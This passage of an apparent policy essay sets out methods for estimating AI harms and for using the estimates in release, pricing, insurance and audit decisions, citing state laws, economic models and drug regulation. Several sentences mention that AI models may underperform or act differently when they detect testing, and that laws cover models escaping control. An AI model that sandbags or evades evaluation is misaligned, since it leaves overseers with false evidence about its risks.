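Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and did not produce a figure. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that there is no useful record of how often people try them, how often they succeed or how many people the attacks harm. Experts can still guess, but there have been too few attacks to check their guesses against.

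Uncertainty also grows when estimates for several steps are multiplied together. Suppose a plan has five steps, and experts can say only that each has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of success. The chance of completing all five is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 32.

Tests of the models do not provide an estimate of the harm. Many measure knowledge, on which models already do very well, while the main obstacles are physical materials and practical skill. In a 2024 exercise by RAND, teams with a language model did not produce significantly more workable plans than teams with only the internet. In Anthropic's trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The figure rose to 1.97 for the next version tested, but the version after that seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small, and a model may underperform if it detects that it is being tested. AI may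 also be weakening the practical obstacles, so the lack of an estimate is no evidence that the harm is small.

### Asking insurers

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress created a programme in which the government shares the largest terrorism losses with private insurers. For about a decade, the Treasury has invented a detailed attack scenario each year and asked insurers what it would cost them (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). All but the smallest insurers have had to answer since 2017.

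The 2026 scenario combines the destruction of several data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the location, the kinds of buildings and the length of the cloud outage, so that every insurer assesses the same event. Each insurer estimates its losses and how much of them it and the government would each pay. The whole terrorism programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year.

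Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. Insurers already know how to estimate the cost of damaged buildings, injured workers and closed businesses, whatever caused the damage. The exercise would also show officials where a disaster would do the most harm, even if the dollar estimates were poor. Critics might object that an AI catastrophe could spread across many countries and set off other catastrophes, which a scenario with a fixed location cannot capture.

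Insurers report what their policies would pay, so the total also leaves out people without a policy, such as a graduate who never finds a first job. The Treasury asks how much an attack would cost, but not how likely it is. In one modelled case, losses exceeded $240 billion. The expected harm is then more than $240 million a year if the yearly chance of the attack is 1 in 1,000, but a hundredth of that if the chance is 1 in 100,000.

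An earlier proposal, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025), would add the missing probabilities. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on past events gives the last two groups a probability of zero. Under the proposal, one team would write detailed scenarios, which moves events out of the unimagined group, and insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The teams would repeat this regularly but stay independent. The separation makes sense because someone who has spent months writing a scenario may come to believe it.

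The authors expect underwriting to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency. But the detail that makes a scenario easy to price can also make it seem more likely than it is. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group to estimate the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although the longer scenario cannot be more likely than the break alone. Underwriters could reduce this error by first estimating the chance of a broad type of event, then the share of such events that would resemble the scenario.

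### Asking a panel of experts

Expert panels can cover more kinds of harm than insurers can. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using a three-round Delphi study in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to rights or democracy on a similar scale.

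The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took no new measures. Five stayed above 10 per cent even with practical, affordable measures. Two of these five, environmental damage (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent), are mostly slow harms.

An 11 per cent chance of losing $100 billion over five years is an expected harm of $11 billion, or $2.2 billion a year. The figure would be higher if the loss went well beyond the threshold. But Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, which may not match how often such events happen. Specialists in a danger tend to think it more likely than forecasters with good track records do, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to join such a panel. The experts also disagreed most about the worst outcomes, which affect the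 average most.

The scale suits sudden disasters better than gradual change. Muller estimates that American data centres do $24.6 billion of damage a year, which would add up to more than $100 billion in just over four years. AI's 15 per cent share would come to about $18 billion over five years. Whether the environmental harm counts as catastrophic therefore depends on whether an expert adds up the years, includes other countries and expects AI's share to grow. There is a similar difficulty with people's overreliance on AI, which ranked 20th of the 24 risks for severity but 8th when each expert on the panel chose three main concerns.

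### When the worst cases dominate the average

Larger catastrophes are usually rarer, and the expected harm depends on how much rarer. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance each year of a $1 billion loss. The table shows what larger losses add to the expected harm if each tenfold increase in the loss makes it 20, 10 or 5 times less likely.

| Size of loss | 20 times rarer at each step | 10 times rarer | 5 times rarer |
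|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| $100 billion | $25 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| $1 trillion | $13 million | $100 million | $800 million |
| Expected harm per year | $188 million | $400 million | $1,500 million |

A distribution has a fat tail when outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get more extreme. In the last column, more than half of the expected harm comes from a loss that happens about once in 1,250 years, so decades of records would probably contain no example of it. Including a possible $10 trillion loss would add $6 million to the first total but $1.6 billion to the last, more than doubling it.

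In 2009, Martin Weitzman described a version of this problem for climate change. He showed that a fat tail can come from ignorance alone. An analyst with little data has to allow for the possibility that outcomes vary enormously, which raises the calculated probability of extreme ones. Each further loss also does more harm as people get poorer. Under his assumptions, the expected loss has no upper limit, and almost all of it comes from disasters that nobody has the data to estimate.

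William Nordhaus replied that this result holds only under special conditions, such as people being willing to pay an unlimited amount to avoid the very worst outcomes. Capping the loss, for example at the value of every American life, makes the answer finite but still imprecise. At $10 million a life, the expected cost of a yearly risk that every American dies is $3.4 billion if the risk is one in a million and $3.4 trillion if it is one in a thousand.

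The cyber estimates probably have the same problem. The experts in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* give a range for the average damage, which does not show how much worse than average a single attack could be. The paper says this probably understates the total and recommends modelling extreme cases separately. In the scenario that human experts estimated, a few very high results pulled the average above the middle half of the results.

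An analyst can report the median, the average, and the chance that losses exceed certain amounts, such as $10 billion or $1 trillion. Readers can then see how much of the average comes from extreme losses. Analysts can make some comparisons without estimating the average. For example, if limiting a model to vetted customers halves the chance of every size of loss, it halves the expected harm, no matter how likely extreme losses are.

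### Starting with slow harms

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes no claim to work for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Its formula needs an attacker, an attempt and a moment of success, and none of these exists when an accountant slowly forgets how to write. The impact pathway is a better model:

Harm = number of users × amount of use × effect per unit of use × value of the effect

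The effect per unit of use is the hardest number to get. A developer can measure some effects before release by giving a new model to randomly chosen volunteers. About 1,600 people with the model and 1,600 without it are enough to detect a drop in test scores of a tenth of a standard deviation, which would cost someone earning $60,000 about $1,100 a year. Detecting a drop a fifth as large would require about 39,000 people in each group.

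A three-month trial can't measure harms that appear later. Researchers could look for early signs of those harms, such as people being unable to do a task when the AI is switched off, but early signs can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers ran a large randomised trial, they found that patients on two of the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as patients on a placebo.

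A staggered release can run for longer. A developer might offer a new AI tutor to schools in a random order over a year and compare the schools that have it with those still waiting. This delays the benefits for some schools, but the cost may be modest. Suppose a new model adds 5 per cent to the $97 billion that AI was worth to Americans in 2024. Withholding it from a tenth of users for three months would cost them about $120 million. That is a lot for a small product, but not for one that could do billions of dollars of harm. The comparison ends once every school has the tutor, so it can miss harms that take longer than the rollout to appear.

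### Borrowing from earlier models and other technologies

An analyst can estimate longer-term effects by multiplying a forecast of use by the effects researchers measured for earlier models. Suppose a developer expects 50 million workers to use a new assistant, and studies of the last version found that regular use lowered skills by 0.02 standard deviations. If each worker earns $60,000 a year and a one-standard-deviation drop in skills lowers pay by 18%, each loses about $216 a year, and together they lose $10.8 billion a year.

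A range that reflected the uncertainty would be very wide. If the release could reach up to 100 million users, and the effect could be anywhere from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.01, the result runs from a cost of $54 billion a year to a benefit of about $11 billion. The baseline matters as much as before. If 45 million of the expected 50 million users would otherwise have kept using the old version and been affected in the same way, the new release adds about $1.1 billion of harm rather than $10.8 billion.

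The effect may also change between versions. A better assistant makes fewer mistakes, but people may hand more of their work to it. The developer can check how well each past version's effect predicted the next version's. If the effect has typically changed by a factor of three between versions, the estimated range for the new version should be at least that wide.

When no earlier model is similar enough, analysts can look at other technologies. Planners already use past projects this way to estimate construction costs. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues found in 2002 that rail projects had cost about 45 per cent more than forecast on average, so a planner can add 45 per cent to the engineers' estimate for a new railway. For a companion chatbot, analysts could, for example, look at Facebook's effect on students' mental health.

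The choice of comparable products can determine the estimate of harm. Tobacco, leaded petrol and social media come to mind because they did harm or are suspected of it. A fair list would also include false alarms such as saccharin and mobile phones. Suppose two of ten comparable products did $50 of harm per user each year and the other eight did none. The average is $10, but someone who remembers only the two harmful products would expect $50. Analysts should therefore set the rules for inclusion before looking up the outcomes.

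### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasters have more reason to be honest about their uncertainty if someone later scores their ranges. For a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten, a standard rule is:

Score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the true value falls outside it

Lower scores are better. Suppose one analyst predicts harm of $10 million to $50 million, a second predicts $5 million to $100 million, and the true figure is $60 million. In millions, the first scores 40 for the width of the range plus a penalty of 20 × 10 for missing the true figure by 10, which makes 240. The second scores 95, for width alone. The second analyst's range was more than twice as wide, but the first scored worse because it was too narrow to include the true figure. An analyst who always gave an enormous range would also score badly.

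*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes something similar for cybercrime, with researchers publishing predictions before others test how much a model helps attackers. Checking predictions against crime statistics is harder, because models improve while criminals, defenders and reporting habits change.

A forecast of a slow harm has to name a result that somebody will measure. Nobody can score a forecast of "the damage AI does to skills", because nobody will ever observe that total directly. But a developer that plans to offer an AI tutor to schools in a random order could first publish a range for the difference in exam scores between the first schools to get it and the last. An outside body could score that forecast within the year, and a developer whose ranges repeatedly missed would have to widen later ranges.

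## Using estimates in release decisions

An accurate forecast affects the decision to release a model only if someone has to use it when deciding. Current rules require large developers to assess a few kinds of sudden disaster, but require much less assessment of harms that are spread across many people or build up over years.

### What the current rules cover

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which lists dangerous abilities a model might have and the safeguards it would need if it had them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three such abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. It dealt with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

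California made such frameworks compulsory in 2025 with a law called SB 53. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and most of its requirements apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish a summary of their assessments of "catastrophic risk" by the time they release a model. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing an act such as a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight.

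The words "a single incident" exclude most diffuse harm. A chatbot that made a thousand people seriously ill one at a time would not meet the definition, nor would a loss of skills that cost workers $10 billion a year. Developers also choose their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the law sets no level of risk at which they must withhold a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Lawmakers amended it in March 2026 to require a framework like California's (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The new maximum is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

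Illinois uses California's definition of catastrophic risk but adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and has adequate internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A developer could pass with a poor estimate of harm, as long as it followed its own procedures.

The European Union's code of practice is broader. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists public health, fundamental rights and societal well-being among the areas to search. Fading skills or dependence on chatbots could qualify, but the developer is the one who looks for these risks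 and decides how much risk is acceptable.

Developers' reports suggest that they will not search very hard for harms. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental cost, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the results). Developers' reports averaged less than 1, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although developers had already shown they could do it. An employee of one developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

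The scores measure detail, not the quality of an evaluation. Reuel and colleagues also left out effects on trust, inequality and society at large, because these depend on how people use a model. As a result, even this list of gaps omits the slowest harms.

### Why a net benefit does not settle timing

Waiting to release a model could still be better even if a full account showed that its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. In an invented example, releasing a model now brings a benefit of $10 billion in the first year. There is an 80 per cent chance that the model is harmless and brings another $40 billion in later years, and a 20 per cent chance that it does $150 billion of permanent damage.

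Release now = 10 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 150 = 12

The result is positive, so a simple test of costs against benefits would approve the release. But if a year of testing would reveal whether the model is harmful, the developer could wait and release it only if it is harmless. Waiting loses the first year's 10 but avoids the damage:

Wait and learn = 0.8 × 40 = 32

Waiting is worth 20 more than releasing now, so the tests are worth paying up to 20 for. But if the developer learns nothing during the year, it faces the same gamble a year later without the first year's benefit, and waiting is worth only 2. If the tests never flag a harmless model as harmful, even imperfect tests make waiting better, as long as they would catch a harmful model more than a third of the time.

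The answer also changes if the developer can stop the harm. If the damage shows up early and withdrawing the model limits it to 15, releasing now is worth 39, which is better than waiting even with perfect tests. Repairing the damage also makes releasing now more attractive. If a retraining programme cut the permanent loss from 150 to 60, releasing now would be worth 30, almost as much as waiting.

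An account therefore needs to estimate how much people would learn by waiting and how much of the harm they could undo, as well as the size of the harm.

### Learning by waiting and learning from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the best-known economic case for adopting a new technology slowly. It models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that have switched will then be unable to go back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that students learn less. In the model, every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best plan is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows.

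In their example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, and the harm takes 20 years on average to appear. Once it appears, half the industries that have switched cannot go back, and each of these suffers yearly damage of one to five times its output. After 20 years without harm, the chance that the technology is harmful has fallen to about 8 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

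A better technology should spread more slowly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. The size of the effect depends heavily on the discount rate, which they set at 4 per cent. At that rate, permanent damage that grows by 2.6 per cent a year counts for about 71 times the first year's damage, and damage that grows by 3.8 per cent a year counts for 500 times. They also assume that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so industries lose little by waiting at first. They would lose more by delaying an AI system that is already much better than what it replaces. The 40 and 60 years are best read as an illustration, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution.

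Their model also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast no matter how few industries use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans thinks this assumption produces much of the case for delay. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he considers harms that appear only when people use a product. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once everyone has it.

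Releasing a product whose expected harm initially exceeds its expected benefit can be right if the harm can be discovered only through use and the developer can withdraw the product. Suppose a product brings $10 billion of benefit a year and has a 40 per cent chance of doing $30 billion of damage a year. The first year has an expected loss of $2 billion. If that year shows whether the product is harmful, the developer continues only if it is harmless, so the second year has an expected value of $6 billion. The expected gain over the two years is $4 billion.

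When nobody can reverse the harm, Gans's model often favours a partial release. He assumes that the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of possible users who have the product. In the case with permanent damage of 150, let x be that share in the first year. The benefit in that year is 10x. A harmful model does damage of 150x if somebody notices in time, which has probability x, and 150 if nobody does and the developer releases it to everyone. The release is then worth:

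10x + 32 − 0.2 × (150x² + 150 × (1 − x)) = 2 + 40x − 30x²

The best share is two-thirds, which is worth about 15, compared with 12 for a full release.

For a popular product, Gans's assumption probably understates how much researchers can learn from a small release. A tenth of a billion users is 100 million people, more than enough to detect a small effect if researchers have a comparison group. Without one, even a release to everyone might reveal nothing. If releasing to a tenth of users revealed the whole truth within the year, it would be worth 30, nearly as much as perfect testing. Gans recommended small-scale experiments over a pause in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024).

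Neither approach helps much with a harm that takes ten years to appear, so a developer that suspects such a harm should avoid irreversible steps.

### The release condition and the pace

Developers usually decide not only whether to release a model, but also who gets it, with what limits and how fast. Rough estimates of harm can be good enough to compare these options.

A hypothetical companion chatbot would bring users benefits worth $50 million a year, or $45 million with a daily time limit. Analysts put the harm without the limit at between $10 million and $100 million, and expect the limit to cut it to $3 million at the low end or $20 million at the high end. The net result ranges from a loss of $50 million to a gain of $40 million without the limit, and from a gain of $25 million to a gain of $42 million with it. The limited version is better at both ends, even though the estimate of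 harm varies tenfold.

The pace of release can also depend on the evidence. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by waiting with learning from use. They study a regulator who knows no more than the company and cannot be sure what the company wants. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can expand a technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might let an app grow to ten million users this year and to a hundred million next year, unless users fare worse than a comparison group.

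A cap works well for regulating companies that gain more from success than they lose from failure. Investors in a start-up can lose only what they put in, however much damage the product does, so they may favour a gamble that is bad for everyone else. The cap limits that gamble but still lets a company go more slowly if it privately learns bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy does better in the worst case, though a well-chosen tax might do better on average. Their proof assumes that a company can never scale the technology back. They leave open where to set the cap and who should enforce it.

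When harms differ between uses, a regulator can also set the pace of adoption separately for each use. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which industries with low potential damage adopt freely while the others wait until a set date. For example, an AI tutor for adults could go on sale this year, while one for six-year-olds could go on sale only after a school trial.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

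An account made before release also shows which missing number matters most, and permission to release could depend on the developer measuring it. For an AI tutor, the developer could test pupils before the launch and delay access for some schools to provide a comparison group. This requirement is far less burdensome than a ban and produces evidence for the next decision.

A developer can also commit in advance to withdraw a product if a measured harm passes a set level. Committing early matters because a product gets harder to withdraw as people come to rely on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. The protest showed that users valued the model, but they might also have protested because they depended on it.

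The trigger needs careful design. If researchers check for harm every month, and each check is independent and has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm, a harmless product has a 46 per cent chance of setting off at least one in a year. Medical researchers avoid this by demanding stronger evidence at early checks. The developer also has to say what will happen if the trigger is met, since switching off an AI tutor in the middle of a school year could do more damage than leaving it on until summer.

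### Price

Economists have asked how a company that cares about society should price its AI. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, start from the standard rule for a company without close competitors:

(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = M ÷ ε

Here ε measures how strongly customers respond to price. M is 1 for a company that wants only profit and 0 for one that wants only the greatest total benefit. M rises if the company wants to avoid disrupting jobs. If a subscription costs $10 a month to provide and ε is 2, the most profitable price is $20, and the price when M is one half is about $13.

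Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI could do the work in each for half the cost of labour. A company that values both profit and welfare should usually charge less than the most profitable price, because the gains from cheaper AI exceed the losses to workers. Only a company that cares mainly about stable jobs should charge more, and only while workers adjust. The analysis leaves out existential risk and any harm that people discover over time. Restrepo belongs to an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which sells AI, though following the paper's advice would reduce such a company's profit.

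An account could supply the missing estimate of harm. If a month's subscription costs $10 to provide and does $4 of damage to other people, the best price for society is $14. A monopolist would already charge $20, so raising the price further would make society worse off. The price of a free chatbot covers neither the cost nor the damage. Competition pushes the subscription price towards $10, which covers the cost but not the damage.

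### Insurance and bonds

A developer that has to insure against the harm it causes pays more for a riskier model, if the insurer can tell which models are riskier. Insurance works best for harms with an identifiable victim and a court willing to award damages, so it suits fraud or a failed medical device better than the gradual loss of skills.

Insurers sometimes use catastrophe bonds to cover rare disasters. Investors put up, for example, $100 million and earn interest. If a defined disaster happens before the bond expires, they lose the money, and the insurer uses it to pay for the damage. In January 2023, the London insurer Beazley sold the first such bond for cyberattacks, worth $45 million.

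The interest rate on such a bond also helps estimate the probability of a disaster, which an account needs. If investors would lose everything in a disaster and demand 5 percentage points more than on a safe bond, they probably think its yearly chance is below 5 per cent, since part of the extra interest rewards them for taking the risk. This would give a probability backed by money, whereas the terrorism exercise for insurers covers only losses. But investors can only price a disaster that they can define and verify within a few years, which rules out the erosion of trust. Nor would a bond be useful for human extinction, since no one would be left to receive the payout.

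A deposit suits slow harms better. Since 1977, American coal companies have had to guarantee the cost of restoring the land before they start to mine. An AI developer could similarly deposit $200 million for ten years and get it back unless an agreed study finds harm above a set level. The money would still be available if the company went out of business, provided the company had actually handed it over. Some states accepted large coal companies' own promises to pay in place of cash or insurance, and three of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

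### How drug approval compares

Drug regulators already make such decisions. A company tests a new drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then often a few thousand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs the drug's benefits against its harms before approving it for sale, for particular illnesses and at particular doses.

Drug trials miss rare and slow harms. If a side effect affects 1 person in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Nicholas Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a serious safety problem, such as a withdrawal or a prominent new warning. The first problem with those drugs typically emerged about four years after approval.

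The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. A trial published the next year found more heart attacks among people taking it than among people taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx's maker, Merck, suggested that this was because naproxen protected the heart. Using naproxen as the baseline helped to hide the harm until 2004, when a comparison with a placebo showed that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew it. The FDA's David Graham and colleagues estimated that by then it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

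In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies of drugs after they are approved. For some serious illnesses, the agency approves a drug on early signs of benefit and requires another trial to confirm the benefit. Companies often finished these trials late, so since 2022 the agency has been able to require that the trial be under way before it approves the drug. A rule for AI could similarly require a study to be under way before release, because a developer has much less reason to start one once the product is earning money.

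Other parts of the FDA's system would not carry over to AI. Unlike a drug, a chatbot may change several times during a trial. A trial can measure most of a drug's harm by following the patients who take it, but much of AI's harm may fall on people who never use it. Gans thinks advance testing works for products such as drugs because trial conditions resemble later use, but he doubts that this holds when AI interacts with people's behaviour. The FDA's approach therefore fits a medical chatbot or an AI school tutor better than a general-purpose model.

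### Who should keep the account

The developer has most of the data and the strongest reason to report a low estimate of harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) concludes that an unregulated market is unlikely to reduce AI's risks as much as society would want. Hiring an outside auditor helps only partly, because an auditor who reports a high estimate may lose the client.

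In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Under the Illinois law, AI developers hire their own auditors. The state can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the law, so a central fund for audits would be a modest step.

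The most practical arrangement may be for developers to supply the data, an independent body to make the estimate, and a regulator to decide. The independent body would need access that the public does not have. California's law lets developers black out trade secrets, and it exempts their summaries of internal-use risks from public-records requests. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, but because of it outsiders cannot check the figures.

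A developer that wanted a low estimate of harm could pick a flattering baseline or unit, run a trial too short to show harm, or call a new model an update. California requires a fresh report for a "substantially modified" model, but each developer decides how to judge what is substantial. Volkswagen even built diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cleaned their exhaust only while a test was running, and some AI models can already detect when researchers are testing them. Requiring developers to register the baseline, unit and trial length before they see any results would rule out several of these tactics. Checking the product that customers receive would help prevent the rest.

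Regulators can also distort an account, because an official who approves a harmful product may face a public inquiry, while people who suffer because a useful product arrived late rarely know that the delay was the cause. The account should therefore report the harm from delaying a release as prominently as the harm from the release itself.

### Objections

Uncertain estimates can still guide a release decision, though some critics disagree, because the decision may depend only on whether the chance of harm is above a threshold. In the case with perfect tests and permanent damage of 150, waiting is better than releasing now whenever that chance is above about 7 per cent. Experts whose estimates range from 10 to 40 per cent should therefore all choose to wait. If their estimates ranged from 1 to 40 per cent, the account would not show which choice is better, and whoever prepares it should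 say so.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different objection in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for a shop or a fraudster, so they think defences belong mainly outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming mail. Much of the damage also depends on customers' choices. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* cites a 2026 survey in which 74 per cent of organisations gave AI agents more access than they needed.

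That is a strong argument against a single harm estimate for everything a model might do, and it supports approving models for specific uses, as regulators do with drugs. The argument is weaker when the developer also runs the application. OpenAI trains its models and runs ChatGPT, so it can measure dependence among ChatGPT's users itself. But a company that builds a loan-screening tool on someone else's model should account for wrongful refusals, since only that company knows who applied.

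Open weights pose a harder problem, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Even if monitoring then reveals harm, the developer cannot stop it, so an estimate before release is more valuable. A developer could offer the model as a service for a year, while the model can still be withdrawn, and publish the weights if no serious harm appears. The drawback is that during that year researchers cannot study the model freely and small companies cannot adapt it.

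A delay can also give defenders a head start. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) considers a period in which chosen defenders get an AI model before everyone else. If they take six months on average to put it to use, the paper's estimate is a 63 per cent chance that they finish within a six-month head start and an 86 per cent chance within a one-year head start. Attackers may meanwhile find a substitute for the withheld model, in which case the delay achieves less but its drawbacks are just as large.

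Companies also argue that holding back is pointless because rivals will release similar models anyway. This can be largely true for a single company whose model is replaceable, which is a reason to apply the same duty to every large developer, as the state laws already do. One company's findings can also help the others. For example, a study showing that an AI tutor's design harms learning is useful to any company about to copy that design.

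The most serious objection is that delay also causes harm. If a medical model would save 1,000 lives a year, each month of delay means about 83 deaths it could have prevented, a loss of some $830 million at $10 million a life. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that stricter American drug rules had harmed patients more by depriving them of treatments than they had helped by keeping out useless or dangerous ones. Even the prospect of regulation can deter companies. Gans cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, in which patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent when companies faced a possible extension of product liability.

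Developers should count these losses, which may well tip the decision towards release, but the losses do not justify releasing a model for every use at once. The 83 lives a month are a reason to hurry only the release to hospitals, where doctors record what happens to their patients. The same developer could give hospitals the model now and hold back a companion version for teenagers until a trial has finished.
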